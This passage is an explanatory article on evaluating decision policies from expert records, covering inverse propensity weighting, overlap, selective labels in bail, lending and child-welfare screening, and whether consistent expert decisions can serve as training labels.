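estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ), adding up only the cases where the new policy agrees with the expert

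Here rᵢ is the outcome of case i, and p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity of the expert's action aᵢ given the recorded features xᵢ.

For example, suppose doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients with a mild illness and 80% of those with a severe one, and the hospital wants to know what would happen if every patient received the drug.

| Illness | Patients | Received the drug | Of those, recovered | Propensity | Recovered ÷ propensity |
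|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 90 | 0.2 | 450 |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0.8 | 250 |

Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 290 (58%) recovered. This understates how well the drug would do if everyone received it, because most of those 500 were severely ill. The weighted total is 700 recoveries among 1,000 patients, or 70%, which is correct because 90% of the mild half and 50% of the severe half recover with the drug.

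Each mildly ill patient who received the drug counts as five patients here. With a propensity of 1%, each would count as 100, and a few lucky recoveries could make a bad policy look excellent. Small errors in estimating the propensity also matter more when it is low. Estimating 49% when the true propensity is 50% makes the policy's estimated value about 2% too high, but estimating 1% when the true propensity is 2% doubles the estimated value.

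*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) limits these problems by setting a floor, τ, and treating any lower propensity as if it were τ. If the floor is 5% and the true propensity is 1%, the action's estimated value is, on average, a fifth of its real value. When outcomes can't be negative and the estimated propensities are right, the method never overestimates a policy's value on average, but it can miss a good action that experts rarely took.

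A simpler approach is to train a model to predict the outcome of each action and then choose the action with the best predicted outcome. Strehl and colleagues explain that this can fail when, for example, the records contain one action a million times and another a hundred times. A model that has to trade off its errors will mainly fit the common action, so it may recommend the rare one because it predicts that action's outcome inaccurately. The risk is even greater for an action that never occurs in the records.

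### The two experts again

The variable expert tries both actions in every kind of case, so the mistakes that make this expert's decisions unreliable as labels also let an analyst compare the two actions. Among 1,000 similar cases, this expert takes the right action about 800 times and the wrong one about 200. Even for the wrong action, the standard error is only 0.035, so the analyst could often tell from the outcomes which action is better.

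An expert who always chooses the same action for a given case never tries the right one on the cases they get wrong. An analyst may notice that those cases turn out badly, but can't tell whether another action would have helped. The inverse-propensity estimate doesn't help either. If a new policy corrects the expert's mistakes, its choices match no record of those cases, so they add nothing to its total and the policy would look worse than the expert on the cases it improves.

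Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, prove that this can happen even if an expert uses each action half the time. The table presents the two possible worlds in their proof as a medical example. Half the patients are young and half are old, and the expert always gives drug A to the young and drug B to the old.

| Patients | World 1, drug A | World 1, drug B | World 2, drug A | World 2, drug B |
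|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young (expert gives A) | Not cured | Not cured | Not cured | Cured |
| Old (expert gives B) | Not cured | Cured | Cured | Cured |

In both worlds, the records show that young patients took drug A and stayed ill, while old patients took drug B and recovered. But if the hospital swapped the drugs, nobody would recover in world 1 and everybody would in world 2. Collecting more records wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds, because new records would look the same in both. Overlap therefore has to hold within each kind of case, and using both drugs equally often overall isn't enough.

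#### Learning without anyone tossing a coin

An analyst can learn from decisions that aren't random. Langford and colleagues show that records from a deterministic policy are enough if the policy takes each action often and chooses without regard to the case. A hospital that gave drug A on odd dates and drug B on even ones would meet this condition. With two actions used equally often and outcomes between 0 and 1, the paper's conservative guarantee requires about 100,000 cases to put an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence.

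The same reasoning applies to an organisation that rotates among several fixed policies, even if each policy depends on the case. Strehl and colleagues point out that always choosing one action on the first day and another on the second is equivalent to choosing each with probability 0.5, provided that both days have the same number and kind of cases. An analyst has to be careful with longer periods because other things can change too. If a hospital changed its treatment in October, a rise in deaths that winter could be due to flu.

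Consistent experts can provide overlap as a group if they disagree with each other. If three of ten doctors always treat a certain kind of patient and the rest never do, the propensity of treatment is 0.3. An analyst can compare treated and untreated patients if chance decides which doctor each patient sees. This comparison is impossible if all ten doctors have the same habit.

### When variation misleads

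Variation in experts' choices is useful only if it doesn't depend on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome. In the earlier hospital example, 30% of 1,000 patients have a faint rash that nobody recorded, and the doctor treats exactly those patients. Suppose the treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

| Patients | Recovery without treatment | Recovery with treatment | What the doctor does |
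|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 40% | 60% | Treats |
| No rash | 70% | 90% | Sends home |

The records show that 60% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of those sent home, so the treatment appears to do harm. The analyst estimates a propensity of 0.3 for everyone and predicts that treating all the patients would give a 60% recovery rate. The true figure is 81% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90%), because 90% of the patients sent home would have recovered with treatment. The treated and untreated groups have no overlap once the rash is taken into account, although they appear to have plenty when it is ignored.

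The decisions in this example vary because a consistent doctor noticed something important. The better experts are at using unrecorded information, the less an analyst can trust a simple comparison of their decisions. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study evidently used such information, so comparing the bleeding patients they admitted with those they sent home could be misleading.

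Variation from irrelevant causes is more useful. For example, the previous case can influence an asylum judge's decision in the next one. This is unfair to applicants, but it works like a small natural experiment because courts assign the cases at random. However, it changes so few decisions that an analyst would need a great many records to learn much from it.

Experts' decisions also show the least random variation in some of the cases where an analyst needs it most. In the cue model of Litvinova and colleagues, an expert may be right only about 1% of the time when nearly all the cues point to the wrong answer. A thousand records of such cases would then contain about ten examples of the right action, and the standard error of their average result would be about 0.16. If the cues were evenly balanced, a thousand records would contain about 500 examples of each action.

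### Selective labels

Sometimes one of the two decisions hides the outcome. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases that person. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It also affects doctors deciding whether to order a test and hotline screeners deciding whether to send a social worker.

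D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could check whether its AI system was right to reject someone a loan officer had approved, because it could see whether that person had repaid. It could not check whether the system was right to approve someone the officer had refused, because no loan had been made.

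Expert consistency makes the missing outcomes harder to estimate. If loan officers refuse a certain kind of applicant 95% of the time, the 5% they approve give some idea of whether the rest would have repaid, assuming the officers didn't choose them for an unrecorded reason. If they refuse all of them, there are no approved applicants who can be given extra weight to represent the rest. This helps explain why *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records include every relevant fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' consistent decisions in place of the missing outcomes, which makes sense only if those decisions are right.

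### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which starts with the cases approved by lenient decision-makers, because their caseloads have the most known outcomes. The method can work even when the decision-makers used facts missing from the records.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and another 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 do. To evaluate an algorithm, an analyst takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and marks the 100 the algorithm ranks as riskiest as people who should have stayed in jail. If 60 of those 100 committed crimes, then 120 of the remaining 800 did.

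The algorithm and the strict judge then release equal numbers of people, but the algorithm's group commits 24 fewer crimes. This comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. But it can't test the algorithm on the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, or show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They report that an algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

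Those two figures depend on more assumptions than the comparison between the lenient judge and the strict one. A rule that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently would release some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. Judges may also care about more than the total number of crimes and may, for instance, try hardest to prevent violent ones. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions in every category, including violent crime.

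In a later study of New York City judges, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. These mistakes resemble those of an expert who always chooses the same action. If a judge always jailed a certain kind of defendant, that judge's records alone would not show how such defendants behave when released, which is the information needed to correct the habit.

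#### Does a strict judge jail everyone a lenient one would?

Researchers often also want to estimate what would happen to the people on whom two judges disagree. In the example, the lenient judge released 100 more people, and there were 36 more crimes. These totals don't necessarily mean that 36% of those extra 100 people committed crimes.

The calculation assumes that the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail, and some others. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. It holds if both judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they use for jail.

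Suppose instead that the judges disagree in both directions. Both would release the same 750 defendants. The lenient judge would also release 150 whom the strict judge would jail, and the strict judge would release 50 whom the lenient judge would jail. If the 150 commit 40 crimes and the 50 commit four, the lenient judge still releases 100 more people than the strict judge, and 36 more crimes follow. Dividing the extra crimes by the extra people still gives 36%, but the actual crime rates are 27% among the 150 and 8% among the 50.

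Random variation in experts' decisions is enough to violate the strict version of the assumption. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, note that two equally skilled experts may rank cases differently by chance. The method still gives a meaningful average under a weaker condition, which is that on every case the stricter expert is at least as likely as the lenient one to choose the stricter decision. Two inconsistent experts could meet this condition even if the lenient one sometimes makes the stricter decision when the other doesn't. Lasting differences in skill can be a bigger problem because they don't average out.

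#### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues tested the assumption on 4.7 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists for the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. Patients usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so the assignment was close to random at a given time and place. The radiologists decided whether to diagnose pneumonia. Here too, one of the two decisions often can't be checked, because once a patient takes antibiotics, there may be no way to know whether they really had pneumonia. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient who was not diagnosed at first received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days.

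If all radiologists ranked patients in the same order, one who made 100 more pneumonia diagnoses than another would miss between zero and 100 fewer cases. But the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it. An analyst who used the standard method would conclude that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

The researchers think less skilled radiologists compensate by diagnosing more patients. According to their model, radiologists on average consider a missed case 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, so those who have trouble reading an X-ray have good reason to diagnose when unsure. Differences in skill account for an estimated 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in their patients' outcomes.

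Patients were not assigned perfectly at random, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the pattern was even stronger at the 44 locations where radiologists saw patients of similar ages. The data also passed the usual informal checks for monotonicity, which test whether radiologists who diagnose more overall also do so within each recorded group of patients. This is more worrying, because an organisation could run those checks, find nothing wrong, and still get the effect of a treatment backwards.

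Bail judges may not share one ranking either. If they all ranked defendants accurately by risk, the extra people whom lenient judges release would be riskier than the others they release. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that crime rises about as much as it would if lenient judges picked those extra people at random. This doesn't prove that judges rank defendants differently, because they could share a ranking that has little to do with risk.

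### Sequences of treatments

Doctors often make a series of decisions about the same patient, and each affects what happens next. To evaluate a new policy directly from the records, an analyst needs patients whose whole course of treatment matches it. The chance of a match is the product of the probabilities that the doctor chooses the policy's action at each step, so it shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows.

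If a course of treatment involves ten decisions with two options each, and doctors choose each option half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received exactly the treatment that the new policy recommends (0.5¹⁰). A policy that always makes the right decision would match the variable expert on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A policy that always departs from the expert's usual choice would match for about one patient in ten million (0.2¹⁰). With the fixed expert, there would be no matches if the policy made even one choice that the expert never makes.

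The same problem arises when one decision has many parts. Langford and colleagues studied companies that show several advertisements on one web page. A new policy would rarely pick exactly the same set of advertisements as the old one, so they assumed that the chance of a click depends separately on the advertisement and its position. Doctors can't safely assume that drugs work separately, because one drug can change the effect of another.

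*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) takes another approach, for settings where experiments on patients would be unsafe. It uses clinicians' records to model how patients change after each treatment, then simulates the long-term results of different policies. In one illustration, an algorithm recommends that a patient keep taking pills, while a doctor would switch to an injection. A method that evaluated only the next few days might miss the harm from switching too late.

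A simulation can combine steps from different patients, so no one needs to have received the whole course of treatment. But it still needs data on the effect of each step. If clinicians never gave an injection at a certain stage of the disease, the prediction for an injection at that stage depends on the model's assumptions. Joshi and colleagues account for this kind of uncertainty by simulating many versions of the model that fit the records. The range of results can show a hospital that a prediction is unreliable, provided the model allows for the true effect.

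### Bounds and small experiments

When nobody has tried an action, an analyst can still work out the best and worst possible results. Suppose an AI system would approve 700 of 1,000 loan applicants. Loan officers approved 600 of those 700, of whom 30 defaulted, and refused the other 100. Under the system, between 30 and 130 of the 700 would have defaulted, depending on how many of the refused 100 would have repaid. This range is valid whatever unrecorded facts the officers used. If officers always refuse the same kind of applicant, more records make the estimate of each end of the range more precise but don't bring the ends closer together.

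D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) narrow such a range with a trial that randomises only whether human experts see an AI recommendation. The experts still make every decision. Suppose each group of officers receives 1,000 comparable applicants, and the AI alone would approve 700 of them. The table shows what the officers learn about those 700.

| Officers | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused | Possible defaults if AI decided alone |
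|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 520 | 60 | 120 | 60 to 180 |
| With AI advice | 540 | 10 | 150 | 10 to 160 |
| Both groups together | At least 540 | At least 60 | | 60 to 160 |

Because the two groups of applicants are comparable, we can infer from the first that at least about 60 of the 700 would default, and from the second that at least about 540 would repay. Combining these leaves 100 outcomes unknown instead of 120 or 150. The method assumes that whether an applicant repays depends only on whether they get the loan, not on who approved it or how.

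The trial can also show how much the advice changes the officers' mistakes. Bad loans can be counted directly. Nobody sees whether the refused applicants would have repaid, but both groups contain about the same number of applicants who would repay. So if the officers with advice approve 20 more of these applicants, they wrongly refuse about 20 fewer.

Some researchers avoid the gap by keeping new policies close to what experts did in the past. Gao and colleagues object that this isn't feasible when developers can't control which cases will come up. Staying close to past actions also prevents a model from correcting an expert who always decides a case the same way, because any correction would be an action the expert never took.

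The direct way to create overlap is to try the missing action on a small random sample. Suppose loan officers refuse 1,000 applicants a year whom an AI system would approve. If the lender approves 50 of them at random and ten default, the estimated default rate for all 1,000 is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Without the experiment, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Approving 200 would halve the margin of error but cost about four times as much in bad loans.

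Randomising individual decisions can also be cheaper than testing complete policies one by one. Langford and colleagues note that the cost of testing new policies on real customers grows with the number of policies. Records of randomised decisions can be reused to evaluate any policy that chooses among the actions tried.

A lender can risk some money to fill a gap in its records, but a hospital can't give patients a treatment that its doctors believe is harmful. Doctors are more likely to accept random assignment when they are unsure which treatment is better, but those are often the cases in which their decisions already vary. The records are therefore most likely to show only one treatment in the cases where an experiment is hardest to justify.

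## When is consistency a sign that experts are right?

Consistent decisions are probably right if most of the beliefs that experts share are true. We can't tell whether those beliefs are true from the decisions alone, because shared mistakes lead experts to agree just as shared knowledge does. Methods that treat consistent experts as correct have done well in tests where the experts were mostly correct, but one failed badly when every expert had the same bias.

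### Combining decisions with outcomes

Experts' decisions can be useful to learn from even when the records also contain outcomes, because the recorded outcome is often only part of what an organisation cares about. For example, Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline has a model that predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. But the call screeners are trying to find any child at risk, including the many who need help but don't need to leave home.

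De-Arteaga and colleagues call this mismatch the construct gap. One of their examples is a model that ranks patients' need for extra care by their predicted healthcare costs. In the US, Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the model may rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones.

Their proposal is to trust experts where they agree and outcomes everywhere else. They first look for cases where experts nearly always make the same decision and no single expert dominates the evidence. They then give each case a combined label:

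- the expert's decision, if the case is in this consistent set
- the recorded outcome, if it isn't

A new model learns to predict the combined label. If screeners nearly always investigate a certain kind of call, each call of that kind gets the label "at risk", even when the child stayed at home.

An organisation can also learn from only one type of expert decision. Suppose that removal from home always means a child was at risk, but staying at home doesn't mean the child was safe. The hotline could then train its model on the screeners' consistent decisions to investigate, but not on their consistent decisions to close. This prevents the model from learning from wrongly closed calls, but leaves it with no training data for calls that screeners always close, because those calls have no recorded outcome.

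The combined labels are at least as accurate as the outcomes, on average, if

P(decision is right | consistent set) ≥ P(outcome is right | consistent set)

"Right" here means matching what the organisation wants to know, such as whether the child was at risk. Suppose the outcome is wrong for 20% of 1,000 calls, and 400 of the calls are in the consistent set. Using outcomes alone gives 200 wrong labels. Combined labels use the experts' decisions for the 400 consistent calls and outcomes for the other 600. If the experts are wrong on 5% of the consistent calls, the combined labels contain 20 errors from the experts and 120 from the outcomes, or 140 in total. If the experts are wrong on 30% of them, the total is 240, which is worse than using outcomes alone.

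This result is almost true by definition. It is hard to know whether the condition holds, because no record shows which children were really at risk. De-Arteaga's group accepts that nobody can test the condition from the records alone.

The method can also discard useful decisions and keep harmful ones. If every screener were like the variable expert, no decision would have a probability above 80%, so none would pass a 95% cutoff, even though the most common decision on every call would be right. If every screener made the same errors as the fixed expert, and the records had enough detail to tell the cases apart, all their decisions would pass, including the 20% that are wrong.

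### Simulated emergency triage

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on emergency patients' real vital signs, with simulated labels and simulated decisions by 20 triage experts. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain. The recorded outcome covered only hospital admission. The experts judged most patients very accurately but often missed younger patients who had no pain but needed admission.

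The researchers scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of patients needing priority that a model catches against the share of other patients it flags by mistake, as its cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

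| What the model learned from | AUC in five scenarios |
|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 0.796 |
| Experts' decisions alone | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Combined labels | 0.858 to 0.860 |
| Two separate models, one for consistent cases and one for the rest | 0.79 to 0.80 |

The model ranked about 86 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly when trained on combined labels, compared with 80 when trained on outcomes alone, even though a model that simply imitated the experts did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The result hardly changed across scenarios that varied how often the experts missed the younger patients and whether all the experts were equally likely to miss them.

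The simulation suited the method because the experts were very accurate on the patients whom the outcome missed, so the researchers also tried experts who were biased against women.

| Simulated bias | Outcomes alone | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All the experts deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and denies priority to all of them | 0.795 | 0.801 |
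| All the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The second and fourth rows show how variation can protect a model from a shared bias. When experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions vary too much to pass the 95% cutoff, so the model learns from outcomes instead. When the experts turn away every woman, their decisions pass and the model learns the bias. A hospital that trained biased staff to be more consistent, without correcting the bias, could therefore make this method more dangerous.

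In the third row, the protection comes from checking how much each expert influences the prediction. The researchers normally required nearly all of this influence to favour the predicted decision. When they lowered the requirement to 10%, the AUC fell to 0.596, about as low as when everyone shared the bias. It stayed close to 0.80 at every requirement they tried from 20% to 80%.

Outcomes are not always a safe alternative. The researchers repeated the simulation with outcomes visible only for patients who received priority. When all the experts turned away all women, the data contained no outcomes for women. The bias damaged both models, with an AUC of 0.695 for the model trained on outcomes alone and 0.594 for the model trained on combined labels.

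### The child maltreatment hotline

The test on real data used 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county introduced its risk model. The records held more than 800 facts about the children and adults involved. The training outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years.

The researchers kept back two other outcomes to test the models. One was whether the social worker who visited the home found the allegation substantiated. The other was whether the agency offered the family services, which can reduce the risk to a child without separating the family.

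They measured precision, the share of a model's highest-ranked calls that had a given outcome. If 300 of a model's top 1,000 calls led to an offer of services, its precision for services would be 30%. The county can investigate about 40% of calls, but screeners choose many of these solely because of what the caller tells them, so the most relevant comparison covers roughly the top quarter to third of calls.

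The model trained on removals alone had high precision for removals but did poorly at finding families who needed services or had substantiated allegations. A model that imitated the screeners had the opposite strengths. Compared with training on removals alone, training on the combined labels considerably improved precision for services and substantiated allegations and kept about the same precision for removals. When the researchers relaxed the thresholds to include more of the screeners' decisions in the labels, precision rose for services and substantiated allegations but fell for removals.

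Logistic regression, a much simpler model, gave similar results. This matters in child welfare because agencies often prefer models that staff can understand.

The results suggest that screeners consistently recognise some kinds of risk that removals don't capture. But the researchers could measure precision only on calls that screeners chose to investigate. A child whom every screener wrongly ignored would not appear in the test, so the test provides little evidence about whether screeners are right when they consistently close a call.

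The two extra outcomes also depend on professionals' judgments. If social workers share a mistaken belief with the screeners, they may substantiate allegations that the screeners were wrong to worry about. Higher precision would partly reflect agreement between the two groups of staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that their method narrows the construct gap, which is reasonable if substantiation and services are good signs of risk.

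### What a demographic check can detect

An organisation can compare how often a model selects people from different groups. For women and men, the gap is

gap = share of women selected − share of men selected

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest calculating this gap for the model trained on combined labels and subtracting the gap for the model trained on outcomes alone. A large difference is a warning that the experts' consistent decisions may be biased. This check can be done without knowing who was really at risk or needed care.

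In the triage simulation, when all the experts turned away all women, women's selection rate fell by 59 percentage points relative to men's (a change of −0.59). The change was between −0.10 and −0.21 for the other three kinds of bias, even though the combined labels did not make those models less accurate overall. A very large change is therefore a useful warning sign, but a moderate one is hard to interpret.

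A change can also be an improvement. If a model based on healthcare costs selects too few Black patients for care, adding doctors' sound judgments should increase their share. The check would detect a change whether it was good or bad, so someone who knows the field would have to decide whether the old gap or the new one was wrong.

The check found little change at the hotline. Calls involving at least one Black child made up 40.5% of all calls. They made up 48.8% of the top quarter when the model learned from removals, and 50.0% when it learned from combined labels. Among calls that screeners had investigated, the share of the top quarter involving at least one Black child fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.9%. The researchers see this as preliminary evidence that the combined labels neither increase nor reduce racial bias.

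The comparison can't detect a bias that both models share, and child-protection outcomes may contain such a bias. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 allegations of maltreatment, using the nearly random assignment of cases to call screeners and investigators. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of this disparity and investigators for the rest.

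If removals in Allegheny County had a similar bias, a model trained on them could learn that bias without using any of the screeners' decisions. Adding those decisions might then leave the gap unchanged, and the result of the check would look reassuring. The check would also miss mistakes unrelated to any group recorded in the data, such as a shared habit of misjudging patients who speak quietly.

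### Assuming that experts avoid bad actions

Gao and colleagues use consistency to fill a different gap in the records. When experts always choose the same action, there is no overlap, meaning no recorded cases of the alternative, so nobody knows how it would have turned out. The researchers assume it would have turned out badly. Their example is an airline that never offers twice the fare to customers with minor delays, perhaps because its staff know this would waste money.

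Their method is for decisions with two possible actions and two possible results, one good and one bad. For each case where experts always choose the same action, they add an invented result for the other action, and this result is always the bad one. A new policy's score on such a case is

P(expert's action) × recorded result + P(other action) × bad result

The probabilities are those that the new policy gives to each action. Suppose a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the experts' action worked, a policy that copies them scores 1 and one that departs from them scores 0. If it failed, both policies score 0 even if the other action would have worked, so correcting the experts' mistake does not raise the score.

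Gao's group proves that, with enough data and correct propensities, the error this introduces is never larger than the loss from the experts' consistent mistakes. For example, if experts are consistently wrong on 5% of all cases, the estimated value of a new policy will be at most five percentage points too low. The error is larger for policies that correct more of these mistakes. A policy that copied all of them would get an accurate score, while one that corrected them all would score the full five points too low.

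#### Simulated decisions

The researchers tested this with simulated people who always made the right decision in some cases. In the rest, the right action depended on two facts, but the people considered only one, so their choices were no better than guesses. The table shows total rewards over 10,000 test cases for the people alone and for a team in which a system sends each case to a person or an algorithm.

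| Share of cases with consistent decisions | People alone | Team, without the assumption | Team, with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1,774 | 1 | 424 |
| 20% | −994 | 131 | 1,723 |
| 30% | −243 | −811 | 2,117 |
| 40% | 496 | −613 | 2,752 |
| 50% | 1,239 | −1,008 | 2,417 |

As consistent decisions became more common, the people did better because more of their decisions were right. The team without the assumption tended to do worse because it had fewer cases for comparing the two actions. Trusting the consistent decisions helped at every level of consistency, as we should expect in a simulation where every consistent decision is right.

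Gao and colleagues then changed some of the consistent decisions so that they were wrong. With 20% of cases consistent, the average reward of the team that assumed consistent decisions were right fell from 1,723 when all of them were right to 608 when half were wrong. This was still higher than the −207 for the team without this assumption, but the standard errors were about 345 and 289, so the difference could be due to chance.

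This apparent robustness may not extend to real shared bias. The researchers scattered the mistakes evenly over the consistent cases, which gave the algorithm no clear pattern to copy. In the triage simulation, the experts' mistakes were all in women's cases, and the model learned them.

#### Crowd workers' answers

Gao and colleagues also used real data to check whether people's most one-sided answers were right. In one dataset, about ten crowd workers judged each of 1,471 Twitter posts for hate speech or offensive language. They grouped the posts by the propensity of the more common answer and calculated the average reward for a worker's answer, where the best possible reward was 0.5.

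| Propensity of the more common answer | Posts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 463 | 0.478 |
| 80% to 90% | 350 | 0.317 |
| 60% to 70% | 200 | 0.085 |
| 50% to 60% | 132 | 0.038 |

If a wrong answer counted as −0.5, workers were right about 98% of the time on the most one-sided posts and 54% on the least one-sided.

The low figure in the bottom row follows largely from arithmetic. When workers split 55 to 45 on a two-way question, a randomly chosen worker will be right either 55% or 45% of the time, depending on which answer is correct. The top row is more informative, because workers who all agree could all be right or all be wrong. Here they were nearly always right, according to the labels the researchers used.

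Those labels also came from people. Earlier coders had agreed unanimously on only 26% of the posts labelled as hate speech, so Gao's group considered the labels questionable. If the coders and the crowd workers misunderstood a slang word in the same way, for example, the workers would all be wrong and still receive the full reward.

The second dataset has more reliable labels. It contains 10,000 small photographs from a standard image-recognition test, with about 51 crowd workers' answers for each. The average reward was 0.9995 out of 1 on the 4,308 images with the most one-sided answers, and 0.24 on images where the most common answer had a propensity of 60% to 70%.

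This is good evidence that when people identify everyday objects, the answers they agree on tend to be accurate. But the researchers pooled answers from crowd workers, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of experts, or whether any one worker would give the same answer twice. Most people can already recognise the objects in such pictures, but members of a profession may all apply a mistaken rule they have learned, and so agree on wrong answers.

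Trusting one-sided answers improved the algorithms. With half the hate-speech posts used for training, adding this assumption raised the total reward of an algorithm working alone from 92 to 152.

### Shared error

Consistency can be useful evidence that experts are right, even if they also make some serious mistakes consistently. Suppose the evidence clearly points to the right answer in 600 of 1,000 cases, clearly points to the wrong answer in 100, and is evenly balanced in the other 300. Experts who follow the evidence will be consistently right on the 600, consistently wrong on the 100, and right about half the time on the 300.

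These experts are right in 75% of all cases (750 of 1,000) and 86% of the consistent ones (600 of 700). Keeping only the consistent cases improves accuracy because it removes the guesses. But all 100 misleading cases remain, and they make up 14% of the remaining labels instead of 10%. If 100 cases pointed clearly to the right answer and 600 to the wrong one, the consistent decisions would be right 14% of the time.

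Real experts do share mistakes: the fingerprint examiners tended to wrongly exclude the same matching pairs. But most of the exclusions that examiners repeated were right, so shared mistakes don't mean that consistent decisions are usually wrong.

Outcomes can hide a shared error by appearing to confirm it. If doctors believe that a certain kind of patient can't recover, they may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then seems to prove them right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such self-fulfilling prophecies affect both experts' decisions and recorded outcomes, so learning from outcomes instead of decisions doesn't solve the problem. This is a particular risk after cardiac arrest, where many deaths follow a decision to withdraw life support.

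An organisation therefore needs to check a random sample of consistent decisions against evidence that the decisions did not influence. Fingerprint researchers do this with prints from known fingers. A hotline could investigate a random sample of the calls that its screeners always close. If it found no mistakes in 60 of these calls, that would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 5% of all such calls were wrongly closed.

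### Agreement after advice from an algorithm

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence that they are right when they reach their decisions independently. Suppose three experts are choosing between two options, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. All three will be right 51.2% of the time and all three wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in about 98% of cases. If all three instead copy an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, they will always agree but will still be right only 80% of the time.

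In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested how advice affects both agreement and accuracy. They asked 643 members of the public to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments from facts such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Participants first practised on ten other apartments and saw their actual prices. After estimating all 30, they each reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

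Some participants reviewed their estimates one at a time. Others did the same with a price from a statistical model beside each apartment. The remaining groups reviewed pairs of apartments. One group saw random pairs, and another saw pairs that they had ranked differently from how most people would. A final group saw pairs of this second kind and also learned how the majority's ranking differed from theirs.

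The table shows how many estimates people changed, and how far the average estimate moved towards the actual price and towards the average of everyone's estimates.

| Method of review | Estimates changed | Closer to the actual price by | Closer to the group's average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
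| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Pairs ranked differently from the majority | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| The same, with the majority's ranking | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

Advice made participants more accurate and their answers more alike, but the changes for the first and third groups were small enough to be due to chance. The model's prices helped most, because the model was much better than the participants at this task.

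Greater agreement does not always mean greater accuracy, though. The model's prices were wrong by an average of $143,200 on test data. If everyone had copied them, they would have agreed perfectly while repeating the model's errors. An analyst who later saw only the final estimates might mistake that agreement for expertise.

The majority's ranking was useful for a similar reason. The researchers trained a model to predict it from comparisons by 800 other people, without using actual prices. The model predicted the majority's view correctly for 98.4% of pairs, and its predictions matched the true order of prices for 88.5%. Prompting people to reconsider answers that differed from the majority's therefore usually moved them in the right direction. If the majority had usually been wrong, the same prompts could have spread its mistakes.

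The prompts worked about as well when people did not see the majority's ranking. An organisation could therefore make its experts' decisions more alike just by choosing which ones they review, and the records might show no explicit advice that explains the change. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that such methods can silence minority views, which may reflect useful knowledge or legitimate differences in values.

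Poor advice doesn't necessarily make people agree more. In a pilot study on predicting crime, advice from an algorithm that was right only 58% of the time had no significant overall effect on agreement. The advice increased agreement on some cases, but on others it led people who had been right to change their answers, which reduced both accuracy and agreement.

The main experiment tested members of the public, and property professionals might benefit less from the advice. It also measured agreement between people, so it doesn't show whether advice makes one person more likely to repeat a decision.

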